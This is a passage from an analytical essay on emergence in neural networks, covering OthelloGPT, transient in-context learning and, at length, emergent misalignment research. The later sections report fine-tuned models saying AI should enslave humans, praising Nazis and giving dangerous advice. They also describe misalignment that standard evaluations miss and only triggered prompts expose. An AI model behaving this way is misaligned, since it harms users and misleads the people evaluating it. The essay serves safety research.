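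According to one analysis, OthelloGPT works out the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small part of it, rather than with one compact procedure. An invented example of such a rule is "if someone has just played C4 and D4 belongs to the opponent, D4 has probably changed colour". The analysis could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact procedure.

The objection concerns how the network computes the board state. A macro-variable can be an effective control even if the process that produces it is messy, just as an interest rate can affect mortgages even if it was set in a disorganised meeting. The board state passes the intervention test because setting it changes the network's moves as predicted.

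The objection is stronger under the stricter definition that Krakauer and colleagues prefer, which requires a compact internal representation. It also matters for how far the network can be trusted, because a collection of local rules may fail in positions that none of them covers. The successful edits on unreachable boards don't settle this, because they bypass the rules that compute the board and test only what the network does with the board afterwards.

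### How weak is the causal evidence?

Krakauer and colleagues see "only weak evidence" for a causal role, which is hard to reconcile with the editing experiments, and in the same passage they call the representations "causally relevant". If they mean that the board representation has little demonstrated influence on the moves, that seems wrong, because two teams using different editing methods each removed more than 95 per cent of the errors when changing a disc's colour.

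A more defensible version of the claim is that nobody has shown the representation to be responsible for the whole ability. The edits show that changing the represented board is enough to redirect the moves, but not that the network needs that board to find legal moves in every position. Nanda and colleagues found evidence that it doesn't. They compared the layer at which the probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the network's legal moves were first correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end.

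They suggest that the network uses simpler shortcuts late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But when they edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the average error was only 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, and the board still influences the result. A direct test of whether the network needs the information about the board would be to remove it, leave everything else as intact as possible, and measure how many legal moves the network still finds at each stage of the game.

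OthelloGPT is also a tiny network trained on an artificial task. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and consider this much stronger evidence for the world-model hypothesis than earlier work. Their results are good evidence that the finding isn't limited to one network. But recovering the board accurately shows only that the models contain the information, which was already the least disputed part of the OthelloGPT result.

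Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a more demanding case in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They found that Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine, internally represents the best future moves and that, in certain positions, these representations are crucial to the move it chooses. This extends the causal evidence from a toy network to a system built to win. Chess and Othello have exact rules, so an experimenter can work out what should follow from each edit. For a macro-variable such as a persona direction in a language model, researchers have to decide which changes in behaviour would count as a success.

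## Persistence: how long and under what changes a pattern must last

An engineer who has found a useful macro-variable also needs to know how long it will stay useful. "Persistence" can have four senses here, and a pattern may persist in some but not others.

| Kind of persistence | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Over time | Dwell time: the average number of steps a system spends in a macro state each time it enters |
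| Under disturbance | Return: how quickly the macro-variable goes back to its usual value after a push |
| Through replacement of parts | Turnover: how many times new parts replace the old ones while the pattern lasts |
| Across training | Retention: how much of an ability is left after further training. Replication rate: the share of new runs, with other random seeds or model families, that show the pattern |

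### Measuring the four kinds

If a system stays in a state with probability p at each step, an average visit lasts 1 ÷ (1 − p) steps. For the coding agent with four activities, editing lasts 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 steps on average and testing lasts 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. The macro state "progressing", which covers both, lasts 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. During an average spell of progress, the agent switches between editing and testing about 1.5 times. Spells vary widely in length, with about half ending within seven steps and about one in seven lasting 20 or more.

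Merging states tends to lengthen visits, so a long dwell time can result from the grouping alone. If all four activities are in one group, the visit never ends. A fairer comparison is with an agent that picks each step at random but spends the same share of its time in each group. The coding agent is progressing on two thirds of its steps, so random picks would give spells of 3 steps on average, compared with the actual 10. With the files-or-commands grouping, spells of file handling last 5.5 steps instead of the 2.6 expected from random picks, although that grouping isn't lumpable.

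Return can be measured by how quickly the agent recovers after someone pushes it into the "stuck" group. Its chance of progressing is 20 per cent after one step, 34 per cent after two, 55 per cent after five and 65 per cent after ten. The gap between this chance and the usual 67 per cent shrinks by 30 per cent at each step. OthelloGPT showed this kind of return when, after a single edit, the next layer restored the disc's original colour.

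Turnover is the pattern's lifetime divided by the average time a part stays in it. If a team of ten agents keeps its division of labour for 60 days and each agent serves for 20 days, the turnover is three.

A measure of how much ability a model retains should correct for guessing. Suppose a model scores 75 per cent on a two-option test before further training and 60 per cent afterwards. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the model has kept 10 of the 25 points it had above chance, or 40 per cent. Without the correction, the figure would be 80 per cent.

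Estimating how often a pattern replicates takes many runs, because scaling curves can differ sharply between seeds. If only 22 per cent of runs showed a pattern, two runs would both show it about one time in 20.

### The stored file

Persistence has to mean more than staying the same, because a rock would meet that criterion more easily than a living cell. A file on a disk can also last for decades without changing, and nobody would call it emergent.

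The pattern has to last while either its parts or its inputs change. Ladyman points out that a glider in the Game of Life shares no cells with its position a few steps earlier, and that a galaxy keeps a steady state for billions of years while stars are born and die inside it. In *Persistent Homology as a Theory of Emergent Structure*, Xin Li treats persistence through turnover as the central problem of emergence, with vortices and institutions among the examples.

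A whirlpool easily counts as persistent because it outlasts the water in it. Suppose it holds 100 litres, 10 litres flow through it every second, and it lasts ten minutes. Water stays for ten seconds on average, so the whirlpool lasts 60 times as long, which is a turnover of 60. It re-forms if someone stirs it with a paddle but disappears if someone cuts off the flow, so the claim that it persists is true only while the flow continues.

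A finished model's weights stay the same because nobody changes them, so their persistence is not evidence of emergence. A behaviour those weights produce can still meet the persistence criterion if it holds across many different inputs or survives further training, which changes the weights.

A conversational persona is a harder case. Suppose developers fine-tune a chatbot on a narrow set of sales letters, and it starts to boast in other conversations too. Raters score its boastfulness from 0 to 10. The original model scored about 2 in every context, while the fine-tuned model scores 7 on cooking, 7 on programming, 6 on law and 2 on letters of condolence. The trait has persisted across three of the four contexts, even though the model computes new activations for every token. The researchers should also check whether the trait lasts until the fiftieth message and survives rewordings of the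 same request.

The result would mean much less if every conversation began with an instruction to boast, because the model would then be responding to a fixed input and somebody would have specified the trait.

The file can pass the persistence test, however, if its owner copies it to a new disk every few years, because it then survives complete replacement of its parts. The working definition still excludes it, because the definition covers only patterns that no one specified directly.

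### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For instance, a model that has never seen a certain code may decipher a new message after reading three solved ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability famous in 2020. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a model can lose this ability after acquiring it, which researchers had mostly assumed would not happen.

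The models were 12-layer transformers trained on pictures of handwritten characters, with 1,600 classes and 20 pictures in each. Every training sequence contained eight pictures with labels, followed by a ninth that the model had to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and each class kept the same label throughout training. The model could therefore succeed either by finding a matching picture in the sequence and copying its label, or by memorising the label of every class in its weights.

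Two tests separated these strategies:

- **Copying.** The sequence showed two classes with labels of 0 and 1 assigned at random, so memorised labels were useless. Guessing would score 50 per cent.
- **Memory.** No picture in the sequence matched the last one, so there was nothing to copy.

An earlier team had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the copying score peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The copying score rose and then fell, while the memory score rose slowly. The training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen steady improvement.

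The fade appeared in models of different depths and with inputs taken from the word representations of LLaMA language models. It was slower with more classes. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, seemed to prevent it for as long as the team trained, although too strong a penalty brought it back. Singh and colleagues used only two seeds per experiment, but a fluke is unlikely because the result was the same in so many settings. They did not train large language models, and they suggest that the variety of natural language may delay the fade in those models.

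In-context learning in these networks therefore persists across new sequences and separate training runs, but it doesn't survive further training. The pattern of rising and then falling also replicates in a high proportion of runs.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with smaller networks, showed that the change from copying to memory was not a simple switch. Each sequence had two labelled pictures instead of eight. A new test swapped the labels of the two classes, so a model that copies scores 100% and one that relies on the labels it learned in training scores zero. Copying dominated early on, the two strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the score on the swap test was zero by the end.

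The final strategy was a hybrid. The network had learned which label belonged to a class, but it could give that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the sequence. It scored 98.7 per cent when the right label was next to either picture, and barely above chance when the label was missing.

In the follow-up, copying became easier and did not fade when one of the labelled pictures was identical to the picture to be labelled, rather than another example of its class. In a larger network, copying showed no sign of declining by the end of the run.

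### What determines the lifetime

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the fade as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. A network trained on a limited set of tasks can learn a general rule that also works on new tasks, or it can in effect memorise a list of the training tasks. The general rule is simpler, so the network prefers it at first. The list fits the training data slightly better, and this advantage builds up until it outweighs the list's complexity. In simplified form, the switch comes after

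N = (complexity penalty ÷ (γ × loss advantage))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

training steps, where γ and α are constants fitted to the network's behaviour. If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, and halving the list's advantage would make the general rule last four times as long. Adding tasks makes the list longer and also brings its answers closer to those of the general rule, so the lifetime grows faster than the number of tasks. In a simple task about drawing balls from urns, the formula predicted the observed lifetimes well, except for the last two.

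The formula also implies that the lifetime could approach infinity if the two strategies gave nearly the same answers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, propose a definite threshold instead. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by K different Markov chains. For intermediate values of K, the network first learned to handle new chains and later switched to recognising the ones it had trained on. The lifetime of the general strategy followed

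lifetime ∝ 1 ÷ (K₂ − K)²

where K₂ is the threshold. If K₂ were 1,000, going from 800 chains to 900 would quadruple the lifetime. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above K₂ the general strategy lasts indefinitely, because the network can't reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

It is difficult to confirm that a pattern will not fade, because an experiment may end before a slow fade becomes visible. Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorisation, whereas an earlier team had reported only movement towards the general rule.

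The number of training tasks may also be too crude a measure. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on 256 linear-regression tasks. They kept the number of tasks the same but changed their distribution. When they removed the tasks' kurtosis, a statistic related to how often extreme values occur, the network kept generalising until the end of training. With ordinary random tasks, it began to memorise.

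Turnbull and Simon also reproduced the rise and fall in much simpler models that can't develop new internal features. These models learn the simple components of the memorised solution first, and these alone happen to work on new tasks, so on this account the general ability is a stage on the way to memorisation. Turnbull and Simon show that, at least in linear regression, the ability can fade without circuits for copying and memory competing for space inside the network. The 2023 study had suggested such competition, and it may still occur in the networks studied there.

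### Can a short-lived pattern count?

Requiring emergent patterns to be permanent would exclude whirlpools and probably every other pattern. Ladyman notes that a real pendulum follows the textbook equation only approximately and for a limited time, and that every physical system on Earth can last only a finite time because the Sun will eventually die.

A better minimum is that the pattern outlasts changes in its parts and lasts long enough for someone to use it. In the 2025 experiment, copying worked over millions of training sequences, each with different pictures. That was ample time to predict the network's answers, change its training and see the result. By this standard, the copying strategy was a real pattern while it lasted.

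Whether an ability persists also depends on whether we mean time during training or time after it. If developers freeze the weights and save a copy of the model when the ability peaks, that copy will still have the ability years later, even if another month of training would have removed it. "In-context learning is transient" and "this model can learn in context" can therefore both be true.

A claim of emergence should state a time span and the conditions under which it holds. "The network learns in context" is too vague to test, but it becomes testable when restated as "Between 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network copies labels from its input at least some of the time." The restated claim also remains true when the ability later fades. Li's definition of an emergent feature similarly requires a stated interval over which the feature holds.

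Researchers should choose how long a pattern must last, and the weakest result they would accept, before they look at the data. Otherwise, they could rescue any failed claim by shortening the interval afterwards. For a product that will receive monthly updates, a useful interval might be twelve rounds of further training.

### Changing the test and training further

A score can persist while the ability behind it changes. By the end of the 2025 experiment, the network still answered ordinary training sequences correctly, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the ability had lasted. Only the test with swapped labels showed that the network no longer copied.

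Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found something similar in models trained on ordinary English. People who read "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. The team inserted random, meaningless tokens into such sentences and used probes to check whether the models' activations distinguished nouns from adjectives. In MultiBERTs, a set of retrained versions of Google's BERT, probe accuracy averaged over three seeds rose early in training and dropped to chance by the end. They saw the same rise and fall in Pythia-1.4B.

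With familiar words, the context stayed helpful for much longer, so the models had lost only the ability to learn in context with tokens they knew nothing about. In small models trained on an artificial task, Anand and colleagues preserved that ability by regularly resetting the word representations, which kept the models from relying on them.

Further training doesn't always do so much damage. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) followed Qwen2.5-7B while further training extended its context from 4,096 tokens to 32,768. The model's accuracy at retrieving information peaked after about 4,000 steps, then declined slightly and levelled off. The ability mostly survived, though stopping at the peak would have left the model slightly better at retrieval.

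Results can also depend on details of the test. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps, for example, failed on new names. Another test is to reword a question while keeping its meaning, which none of these experiments does. Average accuracy can be misleading in such a test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in five wordings, and gets 80 per cent of the answers right. It might answer the same 80 questions correctly in every wording. Or it might have an independent 80 per cent chance of being right on each attempt, in which case it would get only about 33 questions right in all five wordings. Researchers can distinguish these cases by measuring the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every wording.

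### Why persistence is not enough

Some patterns last because they are unrelated to anything else. Suppose a fault makes the coding agent's log run three hours fast. The error appears in every task and remains after every restart and model update. But it doesn't help predict whether the agent will finish its work, and correcting it would not help the agent finish.

Mathematical measures of persistence have the same limitation. Persistent homology, the method Li uses, identifies features that survive a change of scale. For example, twelve points spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of 1 metre form a ring when every pair within 0.52 metres is linked. As the linking distance increases, the ring lasts until 1.73 metres, when it fills in under the method's rules. A feature that survives such a wide range is unlikely to be noise. But Bailey (2026), in *Topology as a Language for Emergent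 Organization in Complex Systems*, cautions that such descriptions do not by themselves identify a causal mechanism. A cyclic process could have produced the ring, or someone could have arranged the points that way.

In the 2025 experiment, one structure lasted through most of training but was a poor guide to the networks' later behavior. Attention heads in the second layer found a label in the sequence and copied it to the output. They formed early and changed little afterwards. When the researchers put the second layer's final weights into earlier versions of the network, those versions behaved almost as they had before. The first layer did change. Its heads stopped passing on information about the previous token, and the network went from copying labels to recalling them. A researcher tracking only the second layer would have seen little change after early training, even as the network's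 answers on the swapped-label test went from mostly right to entirely wrong.

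## Unexpected generalisation: the case of emergent misalignment

A model generalises when what it learned from its training examples affects its behaviour on inputs those examples did not cover. The network that learned to add angles from 100 clock sums and then solved the other 44 generalised in a way its trainers wanted. A chatbot also generalises if it learns to boast from sales letters and then boasts about cooking.

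To call generalisation unexpected, we need something to compare it with. A forecast recorded before the experiment shows what people expected more reliably than their memory does, because people find many results obvious once they have seen them. A baseline, such as the behaviour of a similar model trained on harmless data, shows how much difference the training data made. Emergent misalignment, the best-studied case of unexpected generalisation, has a baseline and something close to a recorded forecast.

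### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The flaws included openings for SQL injection, which lets an attacker run their own commands on a database. Nothing in the examples acknowledged the flaws, according to Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call such behaviour "misaligned" because it conflicts with human values.

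To measure emergent misalignment, the team had another model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is a better guide to how widespread the behaviour was. On the eight questions, Drake and Eberstadt cite rates of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 per cent for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

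*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The effect therefore seemed to depend both on the code and on what it implied about whoever wrote it.

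Before publishing, the team also surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Owain Evans, one of the team, explained that respondents read a long list of possible results, which mixed the real ones with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The commentary *on emergent misalignment* quotes Evans's explanation and adds that many people who later called the result obvious were misremembering what they had thought.

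Mixing real and invented results was a good precaution against hindsight. But the survey, as Evans described it, collected ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, so we can't use it to calculate how surprising the result was in bits. It would be better to ask each respondent for the probability that, say, more than 5 per cent of answers to the 48 questions would be misaligned, and to ask what else they expected. One commentator said he would have predicted a general loss of ability and a habit of volunteering to hack things, but he said so only after seeing the result.

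### Forecasting the effect from a persona

If the fine-tuned model behaves like a malicious character, a measure of that character is an obvious macro-variable to try. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for one inside GPT-4o. It used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, and then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice.

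The researchers selected 1,000 of 2.1 million features for a second test, in which they artificially turned up each one. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. How much this feature increased after fine-tuning distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

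That result was partly to be expected, because the researchers chose the feature by looking at misaligned models of the same kind. Training on mixtures of good and bad data gave a more useful result. The toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became visible at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. Unlike the ordinary test, the feature could therefore be used to predict the effect of adding more bad data.

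Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) uses a simpler variable, a direction in the model's activations. Researchers average the activations over replies that show a trait and subtract the average over replies that don't. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (5, 2) for malicious replies and (2, −2) for ordinary ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the persona direction, (0.6, 0.8).

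If fine-tuning shifts the average activations by (2, 1), the shift along the persona direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A shift of (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but its component along the persona direction is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. The variable therefore measures only the part of a shift that lies along the persona direction, however large the whole shift is.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team found that this shift correlated strongly with the trait a model later expressed. The team also proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before training. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such vectors with estimates of how individual examples affect training, to trace a behaviour back to its data more accurately.

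A persona variable should also outperform simpler predictors, such as the harmfulness of the training examples. Drake and Eberstadt had the examples in four datasets rated for explicit harmfulness, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B models on each dataset.

| Training data | Explicit harmfulness | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
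| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Outside medical advice, more explicit harm was associated with less misalignment, so harmfulness is a poor guide to misalignment. A measure of how relevant the persona was to fitting each dataset ranked all four datasets correctly by misalignment, but a random ordering would also be correct one time in 24.

Another rival explanation is that fine-tuning simply wears away the model's safety training. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far four fine-tuned models had moved back towards the original model, as it was before any training as an assistant. All four had moved about the same amount, including the two trained on secure code, so this measure could not distinguish the only model that showed much misalignment. That model was also the only one that had moved towards the persona. However, the researchers had extracted the persona direction from misaligned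 models of this kind, so the comparison favoured that model.

Nadaf tried to forecast emergent misalignment from the first training step by calculating how that step changed the probability of misaligned answers. Across groups of prompts, the result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change in those probabilities up to 375 steps later. Most of this forecasting power came from some prompts being easier to shift than others, whichever dataset Nadaf used. The calculation didn't use a persona variable, so it provides little evidence on whether a persona screens off the details of training.

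The persona is therefore useful for prediction within the model families where researchers have tested it. Correct forecasts for new model families and new kinds of data, registered before training, would be much stronger evidence.

### Changing the persona

Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o, and the model became misaligned. Subtracting the direction from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. They limited the strength of each change so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Amplifying single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and other adjustments brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates.

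Nadaf's experiment is the most demanding because it defined the variable before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each reply twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once with the same speaker described as careful. The reply was identical both times, so the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf combined these differences into a persona subspace, which is defined by a small set of directions instead of one. The subspaces for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

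The table compares each main intervention with the same operation applied to a random direction or subspace. The question sets differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Intervention | Before | After | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Nadaf: add the subspace to a model that nobody fine-tuned | 0.0% | 45.4% | No misalignment |
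| Drake and Eberstadt: remove the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: add a direction taken from one model to another | 0.55% | 3.55% | 0.90% |

As Nadaf added the subspace more strongly, the effect grew from 0.3 to 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of the answers stayed coherent. Nadaf fixed the subspace in advance, so it could not act as a lookup table fitted to the desired answers, which is the weakness that Sutter and colleagues found in some tests of causal abstraction.

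This intervention has a strong effect, but it is coarse. When Nadaf removed the subspace during training, the model also stopped giving bad advice in the one domain where the training examples contained it. That would suit a developer who wants neither behaviour, but not one who wants to teach the narrow skill without the broad effect.

The result also depends on where and when someone sets the variable. Preventing the weights from changing along the same subspace had no effect (26.6 per cent misaligned, compared with 26.7). Removing the subspace from the activations after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the trained weights, but none worked. In the most closely studied case, about 97 per cent of the persona's activation pattern remained in the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

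### New prompts and further training

Emergent misalignment appears in many settings. Wang and colleagues produced it with bad advice on subjects from car maintenance to law, with reinforcement learning, and in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. They also report that *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. One of the 14-billion-parameter models in that paper gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while staying 99 per cent coherent.

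The behaviour is much less uniform within a single model. Nadaf's misaligned model gave no misaligned answers in 25 of 83 groups of prompts, but on some questions nearly half its answers were misaligned.

A little further training seems to remove the behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5 per cent misaligned.

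Dubiński and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code can still misbehave after further training on harmless data, when a prompt resembles the insecure-code examples. They fine-tuned these models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and the models then showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they told the fine-tuned GPT-4o to fill in its answer as a string of Python code, its misalignment rate was 0.41 per cent, about ten times higher than without the instruction. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning had a rate of zero with the same instruction.

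Mixing harmless examples into the training data left a much larger effect that the standard questions did not detect. GPT-4o trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary chat looked aligned on those questions, but 22.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned under the Python instruction. Even 5 per cent insecure code produced some misalignment under that instruction. The toxic persona feature in the OpenAI experiment, which also rose at 5 per cent, may have reflected a disposition that the ordinary questions missed. Confirming this would require measuring the feature and the conditional behaviour in the same models.

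The team showed this dependence on context by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, some of which were for fish and contained poison. When the poisoned recipes made up 20 per cent of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the remark mentioned a fishing trip instead.

These results also weaken one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for educational purposes looked aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the question had an educational framing like the one in training. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

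Small features of the data can distort tests of persistence in either direction. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the last phase. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the realigned model became misaligned again when retrained on risky advice.

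So the pattern persists across different subjects, models and training methods. It also partly persists after corrective training, although a developer who tested only with the standard questions could conclude that it was gone.

### The search for a sharp transition

Some researchers have asked whether models become misaligned suddenly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls such sudden changes an established phenomenon, citing two studies. Turner and colleagues found that a model learns the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. Arnold and Lörch built an order parameter to measure the change. They found that the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, peaked in size well before behaviour shifted, so the peak could serve as a warning.

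Turner and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The "rank" of the addition limits how many independent directions it can use, and theirs had rank 1, the minimum. To find a transition, one can draw two vectors from the current added weights, one to their values five steps earlier and one to their values five steps later, and compute the cosine between them. If training is moving in a straight line, the vectors point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1.

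Rao and colleagues applied this measure throughout their three phases. It spiked once, about 200 steps into the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with the rise in misalignment or recur in the later phases. The gradient gave no reliable signal either. They concluded that sudden changes inside the model do not consistently track the behaviour. Their result shows that the transition is hard to reproduce, but it doesn't refute the earlier findings, because they studied one base model and mainly one subject.

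The cut-off at 30 could also create a jump, as exact-match scoring can. If every answer's alignment score fell steadily from 50 to 10 over 400 training steps, the share of misaligned answers would jump from zero to 100 per cent halfway through.

The working definition applies in the same way whether or not the transition is sharp. The forecasts compare models before and after training, and the interventions compare models with and without the persona, so the results would be the same if misalignment had developed gradually over the whole run. Emergent misalignment therefore qualifies as emergent in the settings tested, with the limits on persistence already described. A sharp transition, if real, would still give developers a useful warning sign to watch for during training.

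### A villain from the training data

On a deflationary reading, fine-tuning may simply make the model play one of the many villains in the text it was trained on. OpenAI's own summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), explains that models learn to act like different types of people from that text. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona because the persona makes the bad examples more probable and so lowers the training loss. The persona's other behaviours then appear too.

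A calculation with invented numbers shows how a few narrow examples could have such a broad effect. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.99 to the assistant being a careful programmer and 0.01 to it being a saboteur. A careful programmer writes insecure code unasked 4 per cent of the time, and a saboteur does so 60 per cent of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 60 ÷ 4 = 15. The probability of a saboteur is 13 per cent after one example, 69 per cent after two and 97 per cent after three.

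If the user asks for insecure code to use in a class, both characters might supply it 90 per cent of the time. The examples then don't help distinguish between the characters, so the probability stays at 1 per cent. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply this rule, but the calculation accounts for both the original effect and the educational control.

Several findings support this reading. Nadaf's subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt detected the persona in a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, referred to a "bad boy persona" after training that rewarded bad code or advice. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the source of the persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

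The reading doesn't explain everything. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on those same human-written documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned, but they did when the training data were artificial questions and answers based on the same content. Exposing a model to villains is evidently not enough, and it may matter that the model learns to answer as one. The calculation with the two programmers also predicts that the educational version of the code should produce less misalignment than the original, but in Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs it produced at least as much, 4.5 to 8.0 per cent against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent.

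If the deflationary reading is broadly right, there is no reason to think that fine-tuning added a new kind of property to the world. The model had already learned the character from human-written text, and the weights still determine every answer. Krakauer and colleagues might prefer to call the character "learned" rather than emergent. But nobody specified that training on insecure code should bring it out, so the broad behaviour remains a candidate for emergence under the working definition.

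The leverage also remains under the deflationary reading, which helps to explain it. One variable can predict and change answers about medicine, money and politics because villains in stories tend to behave badly in all three areas. A developer who knows that the villain comes from old fiction can still measure how strongly it is present and reduce it.

### Where a single variable fails

Referring to a single persona is a simplification. Wang and colleagues found ten features with strong effects, several related to sarcasm, and different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no model's behaviour matched the effects of any one feature.

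Emergent misalignment weakens some features as well as strengthening others. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active in misaligned models, and that turning them back up can re-align the models. Turning many of the same features down in a normal model has only limited success in making it misaligned, so they are not just the opposite of the toxic persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct. If so, a measure of how far the assistant has shifted towards a villain would miss part of the change.

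Researchers also disagree about how far different datasets lead to the same persona. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap between the directions for financial and sports advice, which had a cosine of 0.57. This fell to 0.04 after a correction for directions in which all activations tend to vary together. The different measures may explain part of the disagreement, but the teams also used different model sizes and training methods.

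Whether emergent misalignment appears can depend on the fine-tuning method. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, low-rank LoRA training on insecure code produced 3.4 per cent misaligned answers, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same data produced 0.3 per cent and moved the model slightly away from the persona. They suggest that LoRA has too little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses a persona already in the model that writes such code. Fine-tuning all the weights on bad medical advice, however, produced misalignment of about 22 per cent. Forecasting from the persona therefore requires knowing both the data and the training method.

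In the most striking failure, Drake and Eberstadt pushed a smaller model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24 to 50 per cent. It rose with all three random seeds. Pushes in random directions left misalignment at or below its usual level. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* had recommended the reverse, adding the persona during training to stop the model from acquiring it.

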